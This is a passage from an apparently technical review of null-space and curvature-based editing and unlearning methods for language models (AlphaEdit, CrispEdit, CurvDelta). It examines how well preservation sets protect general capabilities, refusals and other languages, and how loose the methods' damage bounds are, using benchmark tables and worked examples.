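| SST (sentiment) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| XSTest (correct refusals) | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A score of 0.33 recurs throughout the results. A model that gives the same answer to every item gets this score on an evenly balanced two-way test, if F1 is averaged over the two classes. After 6,000 edits, Llama3-8B had therefore probably stopped distinguishing requests it should refuse from requests it should answer. The score does not show whether it refused everything or complied with everything. Its BoolQ score collapsed at the same point, so the edits probably damaged refusals as part of a wider breakdown.

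Suresh and Hariharan report that Llama3.2-3B's MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after the first 1,000 edits and to 0.09 after 2,000, when 97.5% of its edits were still succeeding. This contradicts their statement that no model dropped abruptly to near zero.

They also applied AlphaEdit to newer model families. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, 99.8% of the edits succeeded on Qwen2.5-3B and 91.7% on Llama3.2-1B, but only 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma-2. On ZsRE, editing lowered accuracy on the edited questions from 2.2% to 0% for Phi-3 and from 10.9% to 0.4% for Gemma-2.

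### Conjectured causes and possible code faults

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may become saturated at around 5,000 edits. They did not measure this, and AlphaEdit's projector never loses directions. Accumulating leakage, which *BetaEdit* measured directly, is a better-supported explanation. The penalty on disturbing earlier edits may also contribute, because Lyu and colleagues found that it constrains new edits more as earlier edits accumulate.

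The sharp drop at 5,000 edits may be partly an error. The four models' CounterFact scores at that point are within one percentage point of each other, even though the models differ greatly in age and size. Llama3-8B still scored 0.52 on MMLU and 0.84 on XSTest after 5,000 edits, and GPT-J's sentiment score was slightly higher than before editing. A fault in the CounterFact evaluation at that point or a difference between runs would explain this. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. The later fall in Llama3-8B's general scores is more convincing because it continues over several thousand edits and appears on several tests.

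They attribute the failed edits on Gemma-2 to a normalisation step after each feed-forward block, which rescales the edited matrix's output. This could explain the failure, since AlphaEdit does not account for the rescaling when it chooses how far to move an output. But it would not break an exact preservation guarantee, because normalisation gives the same result whenever it receives the same vector. They also found that the evaluation had scored a start marker added by Gemma-2's tokeniser instead of the answer, but the edits still failed after they corrected this.

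For Phi-3, they suggest that combined attention matrices may cause errors in the procedure that locates facts, but they did not check this by inspecting the model's activations. The problem may instead be the measurement. Before any edit, Phi-3 assigned a probability of 0.00014 to Paris as the capital of France and 0.00017 to Berlin, although it wrote fluent and accurate text. Its tokeniser splits "Paris" into two tokens. If the first is only a leading space, the evaluation would assign nearly the same probability to any city.

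The edited models wrote incoherent text even at 2,000 edits. The official text-generation code was probably part of the cause, because it can misalign prompts of different lengths in a batch. Replacing it brought the unedited models closer to their published scores, but the edited models' text remained incoherent. Lyu and colleagues did not find such incoherence after 2,000 edits to Llama-3.2-3B. They measured a score of 32.9 for how closely AlphaEdit's text matched reference texts, whereas Suresh and Hariharan measured 1.8. It is therefore plausible that the reproduction still has a fault, though Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out that the edits themselves damaged the models' writing.

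## Third condition: preserved inputs must stand for the whole capability

Even if the preserved inputs leave room for an edit and training keeps every update orthogonal to them, the proof covers only the texts in the preservation set, and users will type others. Whether a capability survives depends on how well the preserved inputs represent everything it uses. Ikram and colleagues call their reference dataset a proxy for the capabilities they want to keep, so it may omit some of what those capabilities use.

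### How far an unseen input can move

At a single matrix, an exact projection also protects every combination of the recorded vectors, as the earlier three-dimensional example showed. Any other input x splits into a part inside the protected subspace and a remainder, Px. The projected update has no effect on the first part, so

‖ΔPx‖ ≤ ‖ΔP‖ × ‖Px‖.

Here ‖ΔP‖ is the largest factor by which the projected update stretches any vector, and ‖Px‖ is the distance from x to the protected subspace.

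In that example, the preserved inputs were (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the weights were (2, 1, −1) and the projected update was (0, 0, 0.4).

| Unseen input | Distance from the protected subspace | Output before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 2.9 | +0.04 |
| (0, 0, 5) | 5 | −5 | +2.0 |

The first input is almost identical to a recorded one, and its output changes only slightly. Each change equals the bound because this null space has only one direction. In a larger null space, an input can lie far from the protected subspace and its output can still stay the same, if the edit happens not to act in that input's direction.

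### Why the argument stops at one layer

A text that combines preserved texts at the first layer may not be safe throughout the model, because the model contains non-linear functions. Suppose two preserved texts, A and B, enter a frozen layer as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The layer computes the first entry, the second entry, and the first minus the second, then replaces any negative number with zero. The result goes into the next matrix, which the editor changes by (0.4, 0, −0.4).

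| Text | Input to the first layer | Input to the edited matrix | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, preserved | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 0 |
| B, preserved | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| C, new | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | +0.4 |

At the first layer, C is the sum of A and B, so it lies in the protected subspace. At the input to the edited matrix, A and B sum to (1, 1, 1), but C is (1, 1, 0), which is not a linear combination of A and B. The induction over layers works for preserved texts because they enter every layer as exactly the same vectors as before the edit, but it does not prove that a text that starts as a combination of preserved texts remains one in later layers.

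Errors can also grow after they appear. Each later matrix passes on the error in its input, an effect CWAC's penalty is meant to limit, and may add an error of its own. If each layer could enlarge a difference by 20%, an error from the first of 32 layers could be about 285 times as large by the last. This is a worst case, since real layers can also shrink errors, but because such growth is possible, the one-layer bound does little to limit the change in the model's final output. To guarantee an unchanged answer for a new text, the editor would need Px to be zero for every token at every edited matrix.

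### Average change under a distribution shift

Distribution shift means that the inputs met in use differ from those sampled for preservation. Let Σ be the second-moment matrix of the new inputs, the average of xxᵀ, and let Δ now stand for the final, projected update to one matrix. The squared length of a vector equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of that vector times its transpose. The average squared change in the output is therefore

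average of ‖Δx‖² = average of tr(ΔxxᵀΔᵀ) = tr(ΔΣΔᵀ).

Σ has perpendicular directions vᵢ, each with an average energy σᵢ, so the same quantity is

Σᵢ σᵢ‖Δvᵢ‖².

A direction contributes to the average squared change in output only if the new inputs have a component along it and the edit acts on it. In the example, that change is 0.16 times the average squared third entry. New inputs could have first and second entries in the thousands without changing any output, so the size of a shift in the inputs doesn't by itself determine whether it is harmful.

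The formula also gives a condition under which protection carries over to new inputs. If the new inputs have at most c times as much energy as the preserved ones in every direction, the average squared change in their outputs is at most c times the leakage on the preserved inputs. With an exact null space that leakage is zero, so the new outputs don't change either. But no such c exists if the new inputs have energy in a direction where the preserved ones have none. The problem is milder with an approximate null space, where a new domain with 100 times as much energy in the loosely protected directions can have 100 times the squared leakage, or ten times the typical change in output.

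Like average leakage, this average can hide a large change to a rare input.

When an edit targets a single harmful example with input k, a projected gradient step changes the output for x in proportion to kᵀPx, so outputs change most for inputs that share unprotected directions with k. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves a related result for unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the data it should forget. In linear regression, retained examples aligned with the forgotten one show the largest differences between the unlearned model and a model retrained without the forgotten data. It is therefore most important that the preserved inputs cover harmless texts that resemble the edit's targets.

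Theory from continual learning does not remove the need for preserved inputs to cover the whole capability. Bennani and colleagues' bound for Orthogonal Gradient Descent applies to new examples only if they come from the same distributions as the stored ones.

### Text the model writes itself

A model's own answers cause distribution shift in every deployment. Niu and colleagues built their preserved inputs from samples of existing datasets, but in use a model reads a prompt and then its own growing answer. In a long answer, most of its inputs therefore come from text it has just written.

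If an edit changes one token choice in 1,000, independently at each step, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of containing no change. After the first change, the model continues from text that may be in neither the preservation set nor the original model's answers. That text can produce inputs on which the edit has a larger effect, which makes further changes more likely.

*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that teacher forcing removes this source of shift from the test, so distortions cannot accumulate. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues found that the weaker editing methods lost the most when the test switched to free generation, as one would expect if errors build on each other.

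Edits can affect longer text quite differently from short answers. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) examined paragraphs and found that models edited with ROME or MEMIT drifted further from the facts than models edited by other methods. The edited models sometimes contradicted themselves or switched from one person or place to another. Scores on short tests, including the usual locality test, were barely related to the paragraph scores. Neither ROME nor MEMIT uses a projector, so this is evidence about the tests more than about projection.

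One remedy is to include the model's own writing in the editing process. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits models to remove toxic continuations. After each edit, the system regenerates the whole continuation and reverses the edit if toxicity has risen. One of its two editing methods projects updates away from directions estimated from a neutral corpus. Hsu and colleagues say this method implicitly protects a distribution, whereas the other certifies individual repairs. The toxicity check applies to the prompt under repair, so an editor protecting chemistry would have to regenerate chemistry answers too. The editor could also run those new answers through the original model, collect the inputs and calculate tr(ΔΣΔᵀ) for them.

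### Rare skills

A skill that few texts require can depend on directions that look unimportant on average. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence. The researchers ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and recorded the inputs to its feed-forward matrices and the gradients at their outputs. From these they estimated how sharply the average loss would rise if each component of a matrix changed. They then took two matrices in each of three late layers and deleted the components with the least estimated effect on the loss.

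| Type of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage mostly affected certain skills and kinds of facts. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accuracy in maths fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science stayed at about 26%. In one school problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original and correctly reached 20, 80 and 160, but then gave their sum as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, barely fell, but accuracy on the rarest kinds, such as a company's chief executive, fell by up to 78%.

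Merullo and colleagues attribute the pattern to averaging. When many texts rely on the same direction, their contributions add up, but a direction that only a few texts rely on has a low average even if it is essential to them. An approximate null space depends on a similar average, of input energy alone, so it may fail to protect the directions that arithmetic or rare facts need.

The experiment removed whole components, while a safety edit adds a change that may be small. The experiment therefore identifies the skills at risk but not how much of them a projected edit would destroy. The recorded text presumably contained some arithmetic and some facts about companies, so including a skill in the preservation set is not enough to protect it if its directions fall below the threshold.

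### Other languages

A preservation set in one language may cover another poorly. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* compares the second-moment matrices of the keys that facts produce in five languages. In Llama 3.1, the angles between the lowest-energy subspaces of distant languages were above 75°. The directions with little energy in English therefore mostly differ from those with little energy in Urdu, so a projector built from English text could allow edits along directions that matter in Urdu.

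An English edit would damage Urdu only if it also used those directions. The same study found that English factual edits barely reach Hindi or Urdu keys, which would limit the harm as well as the benefit. But safety training seems to carry over much better. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on refusals and harmless answers in several languages improved safety nearly as much in languages absent from the training data as in those included. If the intended effect reaches other languages, side effects probably can too.

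That training also affected skills unevenly. It lowered scores modestly on MMLU but more on GSM8K, the school maths test, possibly because of the quality of the general instruction data mixed in. It often made models refuse harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. Further training on preferences reversed much of this, though only one family of models recovered fully.

In *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEdit's projection directly. They made 400 factual edits in each of English, German, Dutch, Spanish, French and Chinese, 100 at a time, using AlphaEdit's usual sample of Wikipedia facts. Their method, LangEdit, recomputes the projector during editing to also protect the keys of earlier edits. They measured general ability on four multilingual tasks: logical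 inference, recognising paraphrases, answering questions about a passage, and finding names in text.

| Average F1 on multilingual tasks (0–100) | Before editing | AlphaEdit | LangEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 69.3 | 60.6 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.9 | 73.0 | 74.1 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 | 36.7 | 38.6 |

AlphaEdit lowered Llama3-8B's score by almost 9 points, and LangEdit avoided about two thirds of that loss. The usual locality test hardly revealed the loss, because accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 31.9% to 30.9%. Qwen2.5-7B's score did not fall under either method. Llama3-8B improved slightly when AlphaEdit made 1,600 edits in English and Chinese only.

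The Llama result is consistent with both a gap in coverage that the added keys partly filled and interference between edits, which LangEdit was designed to reduce. A run that changed only the preservation set, to a multilingual one, would help separate these explanations, but the experiments did not include one. The contrast with Qwen shows that a preservation set that works for one model may not work for another.

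### Long documents and tool use

There is much less evidence on long documents and tool use. None of Niu and colleagues' seven ability tests targets either. GSM8K and AlpacaEval each share a cited source with the preservation sample, so they test behaviour that the sample was especially likely to cover.

There are reasons to expect gaps in what the preserved inputs cover. In a long document, attention mixes information from thousands of earlier tokens into each token's vector, in combinations that short texts may never produce. When a model uses a tool, it reads another program's output and has to write its request in an exact format, so small changes matter more than they would in an essay. If an edit gave each of a request's 50 tokens an independent 0.5% chance of being wrong, about 22% of requests would contain an error.

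An editor can measure whether these inputs produce activations along the directions that an edit uses. Running the original model on a sample of long documents and recorded tool sessions gives a Σ for each edited matrix, and tr(ΔΣΔᵀ) then gives the average squared change in that matrix's output. The calculation needs no correct answers or further training. It ignores errors from earlier layers, so it can reveal a gap but cannot replace testing the edited model on the tasks.

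### Whether a modest sample is enough

Defenders of projection can reply that language models reuse the same few directions for almost everything. In *FisherEdit*, Yang and colleagues found that only a small number of directions exceed AlphaEdit's default threshold. If every skill relies mostly on these directions, a small sample will find them and further texts will add little. GuardSpace supports this reply, since a few hundred harmful prompts were enough to protect refusals. Niu and colleagues' results support it only in part. A mixture of domains preserved ability best, and larger samples preserved it better but reduced safety somewhat, although Qwen's scores differed little.

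In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of sample sizes. MEMIT normally records about 44 million input vectors for each edited layer, which takes 36 hours for GPT-J on a single graphics chip. Its formula inverts a matrix built from these vectors and the new facts' keys. Without further regularisation, the inversion requires about as many independent vectors as the input has dimensions, which is 16,384 for GPT-J.

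Editing performance fell with only that minimum number of tokens. With twice the minimum (about 32,000 tokens, or less than 0.08% of the usual sample), GPT-J's results were nearly identical to those with the full sample. Llama-2-7B needed about ten times the minimum, or about 0.25% of the usual sample, to match the full sample reliably. The overall score included the share of neighbouring facts that survived the edits, so it partly measures preservation.

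This is good evidence that adding more text of the same kind soon stops helping, but it doesn't show that the text covers other kinds of skill, since the recorded inputs came from Wikipedia and the tests were about facts. Gupta and colleagues did not test how sample size affects the model's performance on other tasks, or what happens over many successive edits.

The energy argument has a further weakness. If the protected directions hold 99% of a vector's squared length, the remaining 1% still amounts to 10% of its length, and projection confines the edit to the directions that hold this remainder. The effect may be small for most inputs, but Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that maths and rare facts depend on such remainders more than logical reasoning does. High average energy shows that a direction is widely used, but a low average doesn't show that it is dispensable.

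A modest random sample can also miss a skill entirely. If one text in 2,000 uses a particular skill, 1,000 random texts have a 61% chance of containing no example of it. Whether this matters depends on how much the skill has in common with others. A few hundred prompts may represent plain refusals well because the behaviour is narrow, but "general ability" covers far more. The concentration argument gives better support to claim (d), which concerns average performance on the sampled distribution, than to claim (e), which concerns every input that calls for the capability.

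### Damage measured away from the edit

Recent unlearning experiments show how far damage can spread and how easily standard tests can miss it. They indicate which areas a preservation set needs to cover, but not how well exact projection would protect those areas, since they do not test it.

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject clusters and built 100 sets of 50 passages to forget. They unlearned each set separately and measured how much worse the model became on the forgotten passages, other passages on the same subject, and passages on different subjects. Their main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. They also gave one model a multiple-choice quiz based on the passages. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after gradient ascent.

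| Passages | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Quiz accuracy before | Quiz accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 5.20 times | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.80 times | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Different subjects | 2.42 times | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Damage shrank with distance from the forgotten passages but extended to other subjects. Although perplexity on those subjects rose sharply, quiz accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, so perplexity alone would exaggerate how much knowledge the model lost. Gradient ascent is also unusually destructive because it has no term that protects retained text. Two gentler algorithms raised perplexity on the forgotten passages by only 5% to 65%. The three groups ranked in the same order of damage for every combination of model and algorithm.

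Average scores can miss severe but local losses. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) generated harmless questions, some close to the unlearned content and some further from it. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of the test questions, although the original model could answer them. Standard benchmark scores fell much less. The questions were generated to look for failures, so the 98.7% figure doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would meet one. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) also warns that damage may fall on a small group of retained examples and leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. It tests for this with a separate set of retained examples chosen for their similarity to the forgotten ones.

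An editor may be able to predict some of this damage. Su and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict how much of the damage to the forgotten passages would spread to another set of passages. It used features available before unlearning, such as how similar the two sets were in meaning, length and vocabulary. For Llama with gradient ascent, the best version explained about 82% of the variation when tested on subjects left out of its training, and another version explained 71% on a final held-out subject. An editor could then add texts from the most exposed subjects to the preservation set. The method requires substantial computation upfront, because the predictor had to be trained on the results of 90 unlearning runs.

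## Bounding the loss instead of ruling it out

An exact projection usually leaves no room for an edit, so editors already accept some change to the outputs they want to preserve and need to limit its size. Before the edit, they can use the curvature of the loss to estimate how much damage an update will do and avoid the most damaging directions. After the edit, they can measure the damage on fresh prompts and calculate how far that measurement could be from the true damage.

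### Estimating damage from curvature

Let L be the average loss on the preservation set and d the change to the model's weights. The Taylor expansion behind gradient projection gives

L(θ₀ + d) − L(θ₀) ≈ g·d + ½dᵀHd.

At a minimum of L, the gradient g is zero, so only the curvature term remains. If the eigenvectors of H have eigenvalues σᵢ and the update has components cᵢ along them, the estimated rise in loss is ½ Σ σᵢcᵢ². A step of length 0.1 raises the estimated loss by about 0.5 along a direction with σ = 100, but by only 0.00005 along one with σ = 0.01.

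A language model is rarely at a minimum of its loss on a reference set, so the first-order term does not vanish. Ikram and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the first-order part of the change in loss:

D = ℓ(z) − ℓ(z₀) − ∇ℓ(z₀)·(z − z₀).

Here ℓ is the loss on one prediction, and z₀ and z are the model's output scores before and after the edit. For the usual next-token loss, D is the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities, and it does not depend on which token is correct. D and its gradient are both zero at the original weights, so the second-order term comes first:

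average D ≈ ½dᵀGd, with G = average of JᵀH_zJ.

J contains the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights, and H_z describes how ℓ curves as the outputs change. G is called the Gauss-Newton matrix. Since Jd is the first-order change in the outputs, dᵀGd is the squared size of that change, weighted by how much the loss depends on each output.

Limiting D gives an approximate form of claim (b), that the model's outputs stay the same on the preservation set, but does not strictly guarantee claim (c), which limits the change in loss. For example, suppose the correct token is a rare name with a probability of 0.1%, and an edit lowers this to 0.01%. The loss on that token rises by 2.3, even though D can be as low as 0.0014.

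The earlier two-weight network shows how accurate the quadratic estimate is. Its output is ab, where the weights a and b both start at 1. The correct output is also 1, so the loss is (ab − 1)². The quadratic estimate of this loss is the square of the sum of the changes to the two weights.

| Update to (a, b) | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.04 | 0.0441 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5625 |
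| (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0.0625 |

The estimate is close for the small update, but it is too low in every row.

### How CrispEdit finds low-curvature directions

CrispEdit, Ikram and colleagues' editing method, removes the directions of highest curvature from each gradient. The setting γ is the share of the total curvature that those directions must account for, such as 90%. FisherEdit instead allows changes in every direction but penalises those that would damage other capabilities.

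The exact G is too large to store. A feed-forward output matrix in Llama 3 has 58.7 million weights, so its block of G alone would have about 3.4 quadrillion entries. CrispEdit uses an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces the block with two matrices that together have about 222 million entries. One is the average of aaᵀ over the weight matrix's inputs a, the same matrix that input projection uses. The other is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the model's log-probabilities with respect to the weight matrix's output.

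Every pairing of an input direction with an output direction then has an estimated curvature, the product of the two eigenvalues. The program rewrites the gradient Q in terms of these pairings, deletes those above a cutoff, and converts the result back:

projected Q = U_out((U_outᵀ Q U_in) ⊙ M)U_inᵀ.

The columns of U_in and U_out are the eigenvectors, M contains a 1 for each allowed pairing and a 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For example, pairing an input direction with an energy of 100 and an output direction with an importance of 0.00001 gives a curvature of 0.001, so CrispEdit may allow the change. Input projection would forbid it because that method uses only the input energy.

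K-FAC estimates curvature by multiplying two separate averages, one over inputs and one over gradients, which is accurate only if the two vary independently. Suppose an input feature is active on 1% of tokens, and the gradient along an output direction is nonzero only on those same tokens. If both have size 1 there, the true average curvature is 0.01, but K-FAC estimates 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. K-FAC can therefore underestimate the curvature of the directions that a rare skill needs.

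### More room than AlphaEdit, with a weaker guarantee

For a single layer, the null space of G contains AlphaEdit's null space. If Δa = 0 for every preserved input, the layer's output does not change, so the first-order change in the model's final output is also zero. Every term in dᵀGd is then zero, so Δ is in the null space of G. Ikram and colleagues describe AlphaEdit's space as strictly smaller, but their proof shows only that it is no larger.

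Allowing more updates weakens the guarantee. An exact input projection preserves outputs for updates of any size, while an update in the null space of G may preserve them only if it is small. Suppose a later unit outputs zero for negative inputs, and its input is −0.1 on every preserved text. Small changes to that input have no effect, so the estimated curvature is zero. But an update that raises the input by 0.5 switches the unit on and can change the model's answer.

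Ikram and colleagues compared different projections on LeNet-5, an image network small enough to calculate the exact curvature. They trained it to 99% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, then trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, while varying how much they projected away. Projecting against the exact Hessian gave the best balance between old and new accuracy. The Gauss-Newton matrix came close, and K-FAC tracked it reasonably well, but input projection in the style of Adam-NSCL did worse. This is good evidence that output-side information helps, at least in a small network. They also recalculated the projector whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%, whereas CrispEdit calculates it only once for a batch of edits to a language model.

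### Three thousand edits to Llama 3

For the main comparison, the researchers made 3,000 factual edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used Wikipedia texts as CrispEdit's preservation set. They checked the edits with WILD, the free-generation test, and measured general ability on five benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and ARC-Challenge, which tests school science. The table shows the results for ZsRE.

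| Score (%) | Successful edits | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 50.7 | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 48.7 | 43.0 | 50.0 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 69.2 | 29.6 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 39.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 46.3 | 40.5 | 45.5 |
| LocBF-FT | 69.5 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 51.6 | 54.0 | 75.5 |
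| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit had the most successful edits and kept almost all of the model's general ability. It took about 4 minutes, while AlphaEdit took more than 7 hours. CrispEdit's 3-point loss on ARC-Challenge is only six questions out of 200, and its 2.5-point gain on GSM8K is only five, so neither is reliable.

However, LocBF-FT, which is ordinary fine-tuning restricted to one carefully chosen layer, preserved ability about as well as CrispEdit without any projection. CrispEdit's edits succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of edits. After 10,000 edits, CrispEdit succeeded on 77.4% and LocBF-FT on 53.5%, while AlphaEdit had fallen to 0.3%.

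CrispEdit's lead over AlphaEdit at 3,000 edits also depends on the settings. On ZsRE, its threshold was γ = 0.7, the best of the seven values the researchers tried. At γ = 0.9, which they used for the other two datasets, it succeeded on 71.2% of edits, about the same as AlphaEdit, though it still preserved far more ability. When the prompt contained only the question, AlphaEdit's edits worked more often than CrispEdit's on two of the three datasets. On WikiBigEdit, a collection of real changes to facts in Wikidata, AlphaEdit succeeded on 73.9% of edits and CrispEdit on 28.4%.

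A smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, lost more. After 3,000 ZsRE edits with CrispEdit, its IFEval score fell from 48.3% to 32.8%, and its average across the five benchmarks fell by almost 7 points. AlphaEdit did much worse, lowering the model's MMLU score from 61.9% to 24.9%.

### How many texts the estimate needs

Ikram and colleagues also varied the number of Wikipedia texts behind the curvature estimate, with γ fixed at 0.9.

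| Number of texts | Successful edits (%) | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no projection) | 46.8 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 69.1 | 48.8 | 57.5 |
| 50 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 68.3 | 74.0 |
| 100 | 74.2 | 69.4 | 68.1 | 75.0 |
| 500 | 78.4 | 69.5 | 72.3 | 75.0 |
| 10,000 | 71.2 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| 100,000 | 69.9 | 69.3 | 68.3 | 72.0 |

Fifty Wikipedia texts were enough to prevent nearly all of the measured damage. They protected even school maths, although most Wikipedia articles are about other subjects. This supports the view that many skills share a few important directions. MMLU stayed at 69% even without the projection, so an editor who relied on it would have missed a 23-point loss on GSM8K.

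The threshold γ matters more on some datasets than on others. For CounterFact edits, lowering γ from 0.6 to 0.5 cut the GSM8K score from 75.0% to 43.5% but barely changed the MMLU score. Setting γ to 0.99 preserved the model's abilities well, but only 37.8% of ZsRE edits succeeded.

### CurvDelta's bound

CrispEdit projects the gradient before Adam, so its updates can leave the allowed directions. In CurvDelta, Xiao and colleagues instead build the projection into the formula for the weight change:

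ΔW = P_out δ P_in.

Training adjusts only δ. P_in removes the main input directions and P_out removes the main output directions, so the edit can only pair input and output directions that both have low eigenvalues. This is stricter than input projection with the same threshold, which would use only P_in. Like backGP, it projects on both sides.

Let κ be the product of the largest input eigenvalue and the largest output eigenvalue that remain. No allowed pairing has a higher estimated curvature, so an update to that matrix adds at most ½κ‖ΔW‖² to the estimated divergence. Adding up the edited matrices gives

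average D ≈ ½dᵀGd ≤ ½ Σ κ_l‖ΔW_l‖²,

where l labels the matrices. If two matrices each have κ = 0.001 and an update of length 2, the limit is 0.004. An editor who will tolerate a divergence of ε can check whether the right-hand side is below ε.

Xiao and colleagues tested CurvDelta on new skills by training two models on maths problems, using 256 web texts as the preservation set. The table shows the models' average scores on two maths tests and three general knowledge tests.

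| Average score (%) | Llama-2-7B, maths | Llama-2-7B, knowledge | Gemma-3-1B, maths | Gemma-3-1B, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 | 45.6 | 0.0 | 24.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.0 | 31.7 | 21.3 | 18.1 |
| Replay | 36.6 | 42.5 | 21.6 | 14.4 |
| CrispEdit | 36.0 | 36.9 | 19.0 | 23.4 |
| CurvDelta | 34.7 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 22.9 |

CurvDelta preserved much more knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning on both models. Replay, which has no such bound, did slightly better than CurvDelta on both measures for Llama but badly damaged Gemma's knowledge.

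### Unlearning with curvature constraints

The ICML 2026 version of CrispEdit adds safety unlearning to its tests. Ikram and colleagues report an average capability loss below 1% across their editing and unlearning datasets. That average combines both kinds of task, so it does not show how well the unlearning worked or how much damage it did. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, 2026) presents a related method that uses curvature to restore safety after fine-tuning, by selectively raising the loss on harmful inputs. The method reduced harmful responses while maintaining or improving performance on the fine-tuned task.

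Xiao and colleagues provide more detailed evidence. They tested both CrispEdit and CurvDelta on TOFU, the collection of questions about invented authors. The task was to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget 10% of the authors.

| Model | Probability of forgotten answers (%) | Overall utility (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.2 | 62.7 |
| Retrained without those authors | 10.6 | 64.6 |
| Ordinary unlearning | 14.4 | 38.9 |
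| CrispEdit | 16.9 | 42.0 |
| CurvDelta | 6.5 | 63.2 |

CurvDelta removed the answers without lowering utility, while CrispEdit lost almost as much utility as ordinary unlearning. This result depends on the training objective; with a different one, utility was 60.7% for CrispEdit and 63.7% for CurvDelta. CurvDelta did much worse on MUSE, a test that uses real books, where the model's score for knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 69.1 to 55.8. The score fell to 53.8 with CrispEdit and 46.8 with ordinary unlearning.

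In an ablation on TOFU, Xiao and colleagues ran the control that the NSPO experiments lacked, replacing the low-curvature directions with the same number of random or high-curvature ones. Either replacement made the model forget less and, at the highest learning rate, lose utility, so the choice of directions matters. Keeping Adam's updates inside the allowed space mattered less. Projecting only the gradient lowered utility by 0.2 to 0.5 points, though it also made the forgetting less like a retrained model's.

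### Why the bound is not a certificate

The first step in CurvDelta's bound is an approximation, so the inequality that follows limits the estimated divergence, not the real one. Xiao and colleagues measured both on TOFU's retained questions, using a low-rank version of the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table shows four of their nine settings.

| Learning rate | γ | Calculated limit | Measured divergence |
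|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0000017 | 0.039 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.000000012 | 0.013 |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.000030 | 0.074 |
| 0.0005 | 0.9 | 0.00000012 | 0.041 |

The measured divergence exceeded the limit in all nine settings, by factors of about 2,400 to 1,000,000. An editor with a tolerance of 0.001 would have accepted all nine updates, and all nine would have exceeded that tolerance. Xiao and colleagues point out that both the limit and the measured divergence rise with the learning rate and fall as γ increases. But the limit does not always rank settings correctly. It is about 15 times lower in the last row than in the first, although the measured divergence is slightly higher.

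Several approximations could contribute to the gap. One is that the quadratic estimate ignores higher-order terms, which matter more as the update grows. A rigorous bound would have to add an error term of M‖d‖³/6, where M limits the third derivative everywhere between the old and new weights. Neither CrispEdit nor CurvDelta gives a value for M.

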